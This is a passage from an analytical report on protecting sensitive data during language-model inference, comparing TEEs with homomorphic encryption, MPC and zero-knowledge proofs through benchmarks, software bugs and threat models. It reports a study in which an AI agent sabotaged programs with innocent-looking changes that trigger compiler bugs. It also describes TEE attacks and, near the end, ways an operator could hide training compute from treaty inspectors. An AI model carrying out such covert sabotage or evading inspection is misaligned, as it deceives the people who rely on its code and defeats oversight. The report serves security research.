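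AI may make failures more likely to happen at the same time. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company zkSecurity scanned a proof system with AI models, then scanned it again as soon as newer models came out. An attacker can do the same to every product on the market, and could use a better model to find flaws in several of them within weeks.

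Popa similarly argues that to use a side channel on a public cloud, an attacker usually has to get past the provider's ordinary security and then break the TEE. In 2024, Popa knew of no case where anyone had done both. The argument is strong for outside attackers, but Company B's own administrators are already past the ordinary security, so they only have to break the TEE.

Homomorphic encryption also depends on several conditions, including the hardness of Ring-LWE, circular security and an uncompromised key. The first two must hold for as long as the notes are sensitive. If, for illustration, a practical attack on Ring-LWE had a 1% chance of emerging each year, notes recorded today would have a 26% chance of becoming readable within 30 years. A TEE with short-lived keys has to resist attacks on the chip only while the notes are inside it.

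### What cryptography still asks of hardware

Cryptography lets the hospital avoid trusting company B's hardware, though supporters sometimes present it as a way to avoid trusting any hardware. The hospital still has to encrypt its notes on its own computer, which probably has an Intel or AMD processor, and malicious software on that computer could read the notes before encryption.

The computer also has to produce unpredictable random numbers. If a faulty generator always picked 613 in the earlier MPC example, the second server could add it to its own share, 394, and recover the hospital's value, 7. The security proof would still be correct, but its assumption that 613 was chosen at random would be false. Gloria Z points out that cryptography has always needed correct implementation and good randomness. The fault in AMD's Zen 5 random-number instructions could therefore matter just as much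 to a hospital that never used a TEE.

In Popa's comparison, the trusted computing base (TCB) for cryptographic computing is typically the client software that encrypts the data. The TCB for a confidential virtual machine is many times larger because it includes a whole virtual machine. The comparison leaves out the operating system and processor that the client software runs on, but a hospital that uses a TEE has to trust those as well. A fairer comparison counts what each technique requires the hospital to trust in addition to its own operating system and processor.

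| Technique | Added to the TCB for keeping the notes secret | Added to the TCB for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | Processor, GPU, firmware, operating system inside the virtual machine, GPU driver and model software | The same |
| HE | Nothing on the server | Company B's whole system |
| MPC, two semi-honest servers | One operator's whole system, though either will do | Both operators' whole systems |
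| ZK proof | The whole systems of company A and company B | The program that checks proofs |

Homomorphic encryption has the smallest TCB for secrecy, and zero-knowledge proofs have the smallest for correctness. MPC has a larger TCB than its reputation suggests, because the honest operator's machine is an ordinary server that must not leak its shares.

Designers can shrink a TEE's TCB. Gloria Z describes systems that include only the core of the operating system, a start-up program and the application, with no remote login or software installer for an attacker to exploit. Having no operating system would be ideal, but the GPU driver needs one.

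The hospital also has far more control over its own computer than over company B's. It can buy from a different manufacturer, disconnect the machine that holds its secret key, or check the same proof on two different kinds of computer using separately written programs. A dishonest chip maker would have to send data out of that machine through a network that the hospital can watch. These steps don't remove the need for trust, but a small organisation can take most of them without anyone's permission.

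### Faults in cryptographic software

A theorem about a protocol doesn't guarantee that programmers have implemented the protocol correctly. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) reports 21 bugs in software for building encrypted computations, 19 of them specific to homomorphic encryption. Some of the bugs silently corrupted results. In one framework, HElayers, the same calculation gave different answers with two different encryption libraries, and the gap was too large to be normal approximation error. Other bugs could crash the server. These faults don't necessarily reveal the notes, but a hospital using basic HE would have no warning that a number in its summary was wrong.

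Errors in handling numbers have also affected threshold signing, a close relative of MPC in which several parties hold shares of a signing key. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, used an AI auditor to find seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare. The worst was in threshold RSA, where the code used a number format that couldn't hold all the digits. The bugs were real, and the library now has fixes for all seven. Chaliasos and Pham do have a reason to publicise the auditor's successes, because their company is developing it as a product.

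Proof software has the longest record of serious failures, perhaps because thieves can profit from them. Many of the known cases involve zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. In one bug, a zkVM called OpenVM split a number into two parts and later rebuilt it, but did not properly limit the size of the upper part. A dishonest prover could make 4,095 rebuild as 8,191 and still produce a valid proof.

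*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testing tool that looks for such mistakes. The tool found 14 new bugs in six widely used zkVMs, all of which the developers have since fixed. An earlier tool, described in *Arguzz* (2025), had found three ways to forge proofs, one each in RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. On a set of 37 known bugs, the new tool detected 25 and the earlier one five. Because the new tool still missed about a third of the known bugs, there are probably more to find.

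FlashProve and Sable also need checks of the same kind, such as Sable's limits on intermediate values, and one missing limit could be enough to let someone forge a proof. They are not zkVMs, though, so we can infer little about them from these particular bugs.

Another danger comes from the compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. A zkVM proves that the compiled program ran, so if the compiler makes a mistake, the proof will be valid for the wrong program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that 48 of 88 known compiler bugs could produce wrong output on SP1, a popular zkVM.

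Compiler bugs seem to rarely cause failures by accident. When Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers, most of the compiled outputs were identical, and the rest behaved the same on every input they tried. But when they asked an AI agent to sabotage programs with harmless-looking improvements that would trigger a known compiler bug, it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In four cases, the program produced a wrong result. One of these programs, a photo editor, certified the original picture as the darkened version. In eight cases, the program failed on a valid input.

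Nobody could have caught these changes by reading the source code, because the source code was correct. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compiler belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB). The same applies to software that checks proofs about language models. For example, Anthropic proved a theorem about the Lean code of FlashProve's verifier, but a processor runs the compiled version, so the theorem's guarantee also depends on the compiler.

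In September 2026, one such failure let a thief forge a withdrawal from Payy, a payments network, and take about $1.9 million. White gives a slightly lower figure in *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million*. Tan and colleagues report that Payy had written its own part of the proof correctly and that the bug was in the general-purpose proof software underneath. The cryptocurrency Zcash has had two flaws that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. Wen and colleagues describe one from 2018, when the currency was worth about a billion dollars, and BanklessTimes' *Zcash Patches Critical Orchard Bug That Could Have Minted Fake ZEC* (2026) reports another in its newest privacy system.

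Payy could tell that something was wrong because the money was gone, but a forged proof about a language model leaves no such sign. The hospital would receive a plausible summary with a proof that passed. Wen and colleagues call such forgeries "invisible by construction". The hospital should therefore keep its old proofs so that, if the fault was a missing check in the verifier, it can run the corrected verifier on them and find out which summaries to distrust.

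## Why builders of large models choose hardware

Company A could offer the hospital any of these techniques, but the companies that run large models for the public have mostly chosen TEEs. Their argument has five parts:

- Large models have to run at close to their normal speed.
- TEEs make this possible because the processor works on decrypted data.
- Cryptography is too slow.
- Existing software runs in a TEE without changes.
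- Some protection now is better than strong protection later.

Several of the people who have tested these claims have an interest in the result. Intel supported the 2025 study by Chrapek and colleagues and provided hardware for it. Two of the newest studies come from companies that sell confidential computing.

### Speed inside a TEE

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel servers. They compared the bare machine with an ordinary virtual machine, a TDX virtual machine and SGX. On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine was also 1.8 to 5.4% slower than the bare machine. A cloud customer who already uses virtual machines would lose only 3 to 7% of throughput by switching to TDX.

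The results were worse for models too large for one processor's memory. Across two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. Traffic between the processors needs encryption, and the TEE software also placed data in the wrong processor's memory. People read at roughly 200 milliseconds per word, and the 70-billion-weight model took longer than that.

The team rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud for the GPU test. Confidential mode reduced the throughput of Llama 2 7B by 4.4 to 7.5%, with smaller losses for longer prompts and larger batches. For small batches, the confidential GPU cost more per token than a TDX processor with no GPU, up to twice as much. A hospital with modest needs could therefore save money and avoid having to trust Nvidia by using only the processor.

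*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. With a steady stream of requests, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token by 22% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 28% for one with 30 billion. It reduced throughput by 15% and 17%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential speed instead of the normal speed.

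The larger model also reached its limit sooner. With 32 requests in progress, the confidential machine typically took 20.8 seconds to start a reply, and the ordinary one took 2.9. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity. The two H100 studies used different clouds, processors and workloads, and neither shows which difference explains the gap between their results.

### Blackwell and several GPUs

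The H100 figures cover models that fit on one GPU. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so confidential data has to take a much slower route through the host. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests that the company Confidential.ai ran with protection on and off, each time on the same eight-GPU B200 machine. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. This is good evidence that a TEE can run a large model at nearly full speed.

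In confidential mode on one GPU, a standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. Normally, the CPU collects each finished token while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait. A patch restored the overlap and reduced the loss to about 1% in typical tests.

A second delay comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test with another serving program, vLLM, each step of writing took about 185 commands:

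185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Recording the commands in advance and sending them as a group removes most of this delay.

Working for the company Phala, Yin and Wang (2026) traced similar losses on the B300, another Blackwell GPU, in *The Serialized Bridge*. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, which supports the claim that computing on decrypted data adds almost no delay. However, transfers between the processor and the GPU ran at about a fifth of their normal speed and could no longer overlap. With vLLM's default settings, a model with 27 billion weights lost 21% of its throughput, but changing one scheduling setting reduced the loss to 9%.

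| Source | GPUs | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
| Same | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Same | Four or eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% or 3% |
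| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 21% |
| Same | One B300, one setting changed | Qwen3.6-27B | 9% |

Faster GPUs may lose a larger share of their performance. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 sped up everything except the transfers. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

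The hospital's workload is also one of the less favourable, because its summaries are short and prompts generate a lot of encrypted traffic between GPUs. Confidential.ai measured a loss of about 14% for replies of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for replies of 2,048, using eight B200s and a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

These figures exclude the strongest software defences against side channels. A program can hide its pattern of memory accesses by making the same accesses regardless of the data. Popa estimates that this adds almost no overhead to some workloads and makes others ten times slower. A language model's matrix multiplications already follow a fixed pattern, so its overhead would probably be near the low end, but these studies didn't test that.

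The sources also disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, while Yin and Wang say that access rules protect the memory instead. If Yin and Wang are right, part of the speed comes from leaving that memory unencrypted. They also found that customers who use several B300s cannot check the software that controls the links between the GPUs. The host runs that software, and attestation does not cover it.

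### One prompt under each technique

Suppose the hospital sends Llama-3-8B a prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words. The simplest comparison is how long each technique takes for prefill, the stage when the model processes the prompt.

On an unprotected H100, the time depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights from its memory. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, and You and colleagues list the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second:

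16 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 4.8 milliseconds

The arithmetic takes less time. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or roughly 2 trillion for the whole prompt, and an H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The arithmetic therefore takes about 2 milliseconds and can overlap with reading the weights. Real software doesn't reach these limits, so 5 to 10 milliseconds is a reasonable estimate.

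TurboFHE, the homomorphic system that You and colleagues built, takes 94.5 seconds on the same GPU:

94.5 ÷ 0.010 = 9,450

94.5 ÷ 0.005 = 18,900

Homomorphic encryption therefore makes processing this prompt roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower. The other rows in the table below are rougher estimates, because nobody has tested all the techniques on this exact task.

| Technique | Time for the prompt | Compared with ordinary inference | Basis |
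|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 10 ms | 1 | Estimate for one H100 |
| TEE | 5 to 16 ms | 1.01 to 1.6 times | Range of losses measured on H100 and Blackwell |
| ZK proof | About 0.5 s | 50 to 110 times | FlashProve's batch speed, adjusted for a smaller model |
| MPC, two servers | About 21 s | 1,000 to 2,000 times | FuseFSS's time for 64 tokens, doubled; compared with one RTX PRO 6000 |
| HE | 94.5 s | 9,450 to 18,900 times | TurboFHE on one H100 |

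The proof doesn't hide the prompt, so it can't replace the others. The MPC figure assumes public weights and excludes the preparation of single-use material.

The slowdown from homomorphic encryption also depends on the GPU. An RTX PRO 6000 reads its memory at less than half the H100's speed, so the ordinary model would take about 10 to 20 milliseconds. TurboFHE is slightly faster on that card, at 85.3 seconds, so the slowdown is only about four to nine thousand times. But ordinary servers read the weights once for many customers' prompts, which reduces the GPU time per prompt. For a busy service, the gap could therefore be wider than the table shows.

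### Who needs normal speed

Homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of ten thousand, which rules it out for a public service. A company that handles its prompts with 1,000 H100s would need about 10 to 20 million H100s to handle the same prompts under homomorphic encryption.

By contrast, a hospital with one document would pay about 8 cents to read the 100-word prompt under encryption, at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. Writing a 130-token summary with Cachemir, at just under 100 seconds per token, would cost up to $11. A hospital might accept that for an exceptionally sensitive psychiatric record, but not for every patient.

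The claim that cryptography is too slow also has an exception, the MPC protocol by Gupta, Katz and Miers described earlier. It works only with public weights, which helps explain why companies that sell closed models have not adopted it.

### Why published speeds are hard to compare

Researchers measure cryptographic systems under such different conditions that a faster time may not mean a better method. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems that run language models and similar models under MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. It compares every pair on eight points, including what each system hides, its trust assumptions, how much it alters the model, what network it uses and which costs its evaluation includes.

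Of the 1,891 pairs of systems, 395 had compatible workloads. Only one pair matched on all eight points, and only because the developers of one system had rebuilt the other. The most common conflict, found in 1,422 pairs, was over how many parties took part and how badly they might behave. A system with three servers can be faster than one with two simply because the user has to trust an extra server.

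Missing information also makes the papers hard to compare. Researchers often compare BOLT with BumbleBee, and the two match on six points. But BOLT doesn't specify whether its figures are averaged over a batch of requests, and BumbleBee gives the number of message rounds only for parts of the computation. Better cryptography contributed to the reported improvement in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause. Other causes included simpler models, faster hardware and narrower accounting.

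The table above has the same problems. Its rows mix different GPUs, prompt lengths and trust assumptions, so the tenfold gap between MPC and homomorphic encryption is not reliable. On the same type of GPU, the gap shrinks to about fourfold. The gap between TEEs and homomorphic encryption is too large for such differences to explain. Das and colleagues also cite another survey that puts the slowdown from homomorphic encryption on the order of ten thousand times.

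Cryptography compares less favourably with hardware as models get larger. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, then stopped growing. They project that a 70-billion-weight model would take about two minutes per token with SIGMA, an MPC system, and 2.3 hours with BumbleBee. SIGMA would also need 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys, which would take 20 minutes to send over their reference network. Newer systems should do somewhat better, but TEEs already run a model three times as large with a performance loss of a few per cent.

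### Whether existing software runs unchanged

Popa explains that programmers had to port their programs to SGX, an early TEE, and that the industry developed confidential virtual machines to spare them this work. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, where an incompletely supported system call could slow a program down badly. They also report that programs for Nvidia GPUs run in confidential mode without changes.

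The software runs unchanged, but it may run slowly. The losses of 34 to 39% on the B200 came from unmodified software, and the losses near 1% came from patched software. Slowdowns are also harder to diagnose, because confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling tools that could leak information.

Security takes extra work too. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX users have to encrypt their own disks, and Popa warns that customers must also set up attestation, distribute keys and control who may see each part of the data. Popa's company sells software for these tasks.

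Cryptography still takes much more work than hardware. Someone has to replace functions such as softmax, choose the encryption settings and test whether the altered model still gives good answers. Even with TurboFHE, a specialist has to write the encrypted version of the model. Company A would have to repeat much of this work whenever it changed its model's design.

### What the companies have built

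Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute on servers with its own chips. In June 2026, Apple's AI executive Amar Subramanya said the company had extended it to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, according to Sina's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026). *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, confirmed that the company's new FM Cloud Pro model would run on Nvidia GPUs. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and that Federighi says Apple never stores users' data.

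Apple designed the chips in its own servers and controlled the machines. Its most advanced model now depends on Nvidia's chips in another company's data centres, so Apple's customers have to trust those companies too. Apple already has expertise in homomorphic encryption, which it uses for simple lookups, so its choice of hardware protection for large models suggests that it considers encrypted inference too slow for them.

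Google rents H100s with Intel TDX to other companies, and Wang and colleagues tested this service. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini on its own AI chips for tasks too demanding for a phone. Google says even its own staff cannot see the data. Meta built Private Processing to offer AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, while keeping its promise that nobody outside a conversation can read the messages.

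In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design, not a working service, that describes two ways to protect the GPU or other AI chip. If the chip has its own TEE, it can receive encrypted data and decrypt it internally. If it doesn't, the designers can attach it to the processor's TEE as an extension. They chose hardware because they consider homomorphic encryption too immature for AI at this scale. They also want model owners to be able to run models close to users, for faster replies, without handing over the weights.

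### Whether the gap is closing

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster, so a decision based on its speed could soon be out of date. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base under encryption on one A100, while TurboFHE took 24.6 seconds, about 24.5 times faster.

Three more improvements of that size would close the gap. They would cut the time for the Llama-3-8B prompt from 94.5 seconds to 3.9 seconds, then to 0.16 seconds, and then to about 6 milliseconds, which is ordinary speed.

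Such improvements may not continue, because most of the gain came from moving THOR's method to better GPU software, which designers can do only once. You et al. also ran THOR's method on Cerium, an existing framework, where one of BERT's 12 layers took 5.16 seconds, or about 62 seconds for the whole model at that rate. TurboFHE itself contributed a speedup of about 2.5 times.

Progress on larger models has also been slower. For the Llama-3-8B prompt, TurboFHE was only 1.36 times as fast as Sylph on one RTX PRO 6000, and slightly slower on eight. Ordinary inference also keeps improving, so encrypted inference has to improve faster to close the gap.

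Encrypted inference could become useful well before it is as fast as ordinary inference. To write at reading pace, a model has to produce a token about every 150 milliseconds. Cachemir would need to become about 650 times faster to do this, which would take two successive speedups as large as the one from THOR to TurboFHE. Even then, it would use perhaps 30 times as much GPU time as an ordinary model, so it would suit customers willing to pay heavily for secrecy.

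### Protection now or later

Supporters of TEEs argue that, until then, the practical alternative is no protection at all. This is a good argument when a hospital already sends readable notes to company A's model, because moving the same work into a TEE makes the notes harder to steal with little loss of speed.

The argument is weaker for organisations that currently send no data to outside machines. Chrapek and colleagues mention that security worries have led some companies to ban language models internally. If such a company lifts its ban because of a TEE, data that used to stay in-house will go to someone else's machine. The company should compare using the TEE with keeping the data in-house, perhaps by running a smaller model on its own computers.

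Company A faces a similar decision about its weights. In a report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, when it is available, to protect models with dangerous capabilities from highly capable attackers, including governments. But RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attacks. Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks such as those using memory interposers from their guarantees, so their current products don't meet that requirement on their own.

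## Which adversaries the hardware guarantee does not stop

Whether a TEE's weaker guarantee is enough for the hospital depends on who wants its notes. A stranger who has to break into company B starts with far less of what an attacker needs than a technician who works there, and company B itself already has most of it.

### Outside intruders and curious administrators

The TEE does best against outsiders, who, as Popa points out, have to defeat both the provider's ordinary security and the chip. Popa adds that when researchers find a flaw in the chip, providers typically patch it quickly, and their ordinary security keeps intruders out in the meantime. (A TEE in a customer's own computer lacks that outer barrier.)

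Popa said in 2024 that nobody was known to have done both, and that still seemed to be true in early December 2026. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. But an attack may leave no evidence. In 2022, researchers found that two processor flaws could have exposed every private transaction ever made on Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* says that nobody can know for certain whether someone had already tried to exploit the flaws.

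Popa's argument has also become somewhat weaker since 2024. AMD took nearly four months to release its first firmware against Fabricked, which is a long time to rely on the outer barrier alone. The source code for *Mior* is now public, so an intruder no longer has to develop that attack from scratch. An intruder who takes over company B's hypervisor has passed the outer barrier and gained much of the access needed to defeat the second.

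A curious administrator at company B is already past the first barrier, but the TEE still stops casual snooping. To see more, the administrator would have to attack the employer's machine, for example by installing a malicious hypervisor. Few people would risk their jobs and prosecution to read a stranger's medical notes, but someone might for a large enough bribe.

### Technicians, contractors and suppliers

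Interposer attacks require physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a rogue technician, administrator or contractor, or someone who swaps in a modified memory module while the server is in transit. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also consider it realistic for someone to tamper with the modules during manufacture.

Defenders point to guards and cameras. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical controls. The essay was written by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once an attacker reaches the server, but the attacker must bring in the equipment, install it on a running machine and retrieve the data, which the essay argues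 would be hard to do without leaving traces or alerting a potential whistleblower.

This is less reassuring for DDRop's smaller board, because a technician with a legitimate reason to replace a memory module could probably install the board without help. Guards might also let it through if it arrived inside a new server. But a lone technician or dishonest courier would also need control of the hypervisor and BIOS, which would require an accomplice or a stolen administrator account. The attack therefore better suits an organised group.

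Ethereum IPTF advises against TEEs when supply-chain compromise is a realistic threat. It rates TEEs at levels 2 to 4 on a seven-level scale of security assurance, compared with 5 to 7 for hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that many organisations use to guard important keys. Contracts with the operator only partly close this gap.

### Checking where the machine is

Guards don't help when attackers use their own server, because standard attestation identifies the chip and the software but not who has the machine. The Ritual employee's essay treats custody of the machine as a separate guarantee and compares how cloud companies provide it.

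| Service | Does attestation show who has the machine? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google's confidential virtual machines | No | Google's published firmware produces the same kind of report on anyone's TDX server |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, Microsoft signs for it | The chip's report measures Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's operating system |
| Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Yes, Amazon signs the whole report | Memory is not encrypted, so customers have to trust Amazon |
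| Smaller hosts, such as OVH | No | A report from the host looks the same as one from an attacker's garage |

Google signs statements about where programs run in Confidential Space, a service more restricted than its ordinary confidential virtual machines. It was reportedly working on something similar for those virtual machines.

Intel has specified a way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not yet available when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. The Proof of Cloud alliance instead relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider has a given machine. They must check each processor separately, so this doesn't scale well. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper, proposes an automatic check that links the TEE's report to one from a TPM, a security component that records how the host machine started. The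 alliance plans to use the automatic check but has not yet deployed it.

Location checks would help the hospital reject a machine in a thief's garage. They do much less against company B, which may itself sign the statement. Sardar (2025) objects in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* that public cloud customers can rely only on the provider's claim about where a machine is, which is a problem for a hospital whose notes must legally stay in one country. The security company Hacken says relying on the cloud in this way "changes trust" because it makes physical attacks harder but adds insider threats and dependence on a few large providers.

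### The cloud company itself

Company B can use every attack described so far, as well as others that need no interposer. When a virtual machine starts, its host supplies tables describing the hardware. These can contain code that the customer's operating system runs with access to private memory. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, reproduced such an attack on an SEV-SNP server. The Ritual employee's essay points out that Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so customers have nothing to compare them with. It concludes that Google could easily put a back door in its confidential virtual machines, but doesn't suggest that Google has done so.

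Company B also decides which machine handles each request. Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, warns in *Move fast, make shit* that a provider with a single compromised machine could send a chosen target's requests to it.

Designers of private AI services try to prevent this by hiding who sent each request. Gloria Z describes relays and other measures that keep whoever controls the routing from singling out one user. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is compromised. If company B can direct the hospital's note to it, the attack always reaches its target. If the routing is random and company B can't recognise the hospital, the chance for any one note is 0.1%. But for 1,000 notes, the chance that at least one passes through the bad machine is

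1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

or 63%. Random routing therefore protects a particular patient much better than it protects a hospital with thousands of patients. It is also easier to arrange for an anonymous phone user than for a hospital with its own account and network.

The hospital could hire experts to review the whole system, but they may miss something. According to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's AI system extensively but did not find the relay attack that could divert users' data to another machine.

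Defenders also argue that company B has no reason to cheat. If that is true, the hospital has little to fear, but relying on it means trusting company B, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. Glaze says that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense for a cloud company, since a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. Popa likewise tells users of TEEs to assume that the provider is well-intended and follows good security practices.

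The hospital could negotiate a contract that gives it some further protection. Ethereum IPTF notes that two institutions can agree on audit rights and physical controls, whereas an ordinary user has no independent way to check the hardware or the operator. Someone using an AI feature in a messaging app could not negotiate such terms.

### Governments that compel access

A government can use legal demands instead of sneaking past the guards. The Ritual employee's essay cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay overstates what these letters can obtain, since US law limits them to information such as subscriber and billing records. To get the notes themselves, the government would need a different power, such as a surveillance court's order, which can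 also be secret.

The essay argues that a government would need help from both the cloud company, which controls the machine's surroundings, and the chip vendor, which may have kept its secret keys, though the essay admits that the point about the keys is speculative. Interposers make the vendor's help less necessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled physical access as one way to install their interposer. An order to company B alone could provide everything DDRop requires.

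In a passage quoted in the essay, Glaze calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, but still sees a benefit in confidential computing, describing its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". This is a sensible defence against routine requests. If the police ask company B for a patient's notes, it can reply that it has no readable copy, and the police would have to make it attack its own server to get one. That would stop most police forces, but an intelligence agency with a strong interest in the notes could easily afford the equipment for the attack.

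### Anonymous operators in blockchain networks

Some blockchain networks use TEEs so that strangers' computers can process private transactions. In the most open networks, anyone with a suitable chip can join. The operators own the machines, can tamper with them for as long as they like, and may be anonymous, so guards, contracts and reputation offer little protection.

Adding more operators makes the secrecy worse if each machine holds the same secret. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of breaking its own chip. With 20 operators, the chance that at least one succeeds is

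1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

or 18%. Correctness works the other way. If all 20 run the same computation, a single honest operator can notice that the others have given a different answer.

In September 2025, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received its master secret. Secret Network says that the attack threatened the privacy of transactions but not users' money, and that the researchers assured it they had taken nothing from the live network. In response, it suspended the admission of new machines, made a list of trusted ones and replaced the master secret in case somebody else had already discovered the technique. It then planned to admit new machines by a vote of its members, or automatically if they ran in Microsoft's cloud.

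Phala, another of the affected networks, said it had found no evidence of compromise and that strangers could not simply add SGX machines. It announced it would abandon SGX, and Hacken reports that Phala chose Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing instead. Four weeks after WireTap became public, TEE.fail broke TDX too, and the researchers tested the attack on Phala's software.

Oasis said its layered design had kept it secure. Its members vote on who may run the machines that manage keys, and it regularly replaces the keys that protect transactions. Its critical parts also used the original version of SGX. That version is slower, but it was safer in this case because its memory encryption includes the freshness protection that Intel later dropped for large servers.

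As a lasting consequence, these networks are less open. The WireTap researchers recommended against letting arbitrary participants join as trusted machines. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response either already had or introduced controls on who could join, beyond requiring a valid attestation.

None of these attacks is known to have led to a theft, but in June 2026 somebody stole about $1.7 million from Taiko, an Ethereum-based network that used SGX to check transactions. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains that Taiko's signing key had been posted in a public code repository, and that its attestation check accepted TEEs running in debug mode, which leaves their memory unprotected. The thief used these two mistakes to get forged transactions accepted. Taiko stopped processing transactions and urged users to withdraw their money, according to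 The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*.

Intel's chip worked as designed in the Taiko theft, so the case is little evidence about interposers. It suggests that thieves prefer to exploit ordinary mistakes when they can find them. Cryptographic software can contain such mistakes too. The day after the Taiko theft, a cryptocurrency wallet called SecondFi disclosed that thieves could work out users' keys because its software left a secret number out of a calculation. The theft, which did not involve a TEE, took about $2.4 million.

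### A country that signs an AI treaty

Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models and use attestation to check compliance. Gloria Z, writing for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what a TEE would have to withstand in that role. The country under inspection might have access to the data centre before the inspectors arrive, influence over the chip vendor, and a large intelligence service. It would also have a strong reason to cheat, because it might believe its rivals were cheating.

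A country cheating on a treaty could spend months attacking its own chips. It only has to produce reports that make a forbidden training run look like permitted work, without stealing anyone's data. Gloria Z therefore considers interposer attacks relatively easy for such a country, even though cameras and locked cages deter them in ordinary data centres.

Genuine reports would not be enough either, because each one covers a single virtual machine. The same server could start another virtual machine that the inspectors never hear about. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of them, the hidden GPUs perform 10^17 operations per second. A treaty proposed by the institute has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations, which they would reach in

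10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days.

Gloria Z suggests several ways to find hidden work. Inspectors could measure the data centre's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training and answering users' prompts. They could rerun randomly chosen declared jobs. They could also demand a quick calculation using the weights that a GPU is supposed to have in memory, which would take too long if the GPU had to fetch them from elsewhere. The electricity and network measurements seem especially useful because inspectors can make them with their own instruments, without relying on the chip. But nobody has yet shown how to combine such checks into a tight enough limit on hidden computing.

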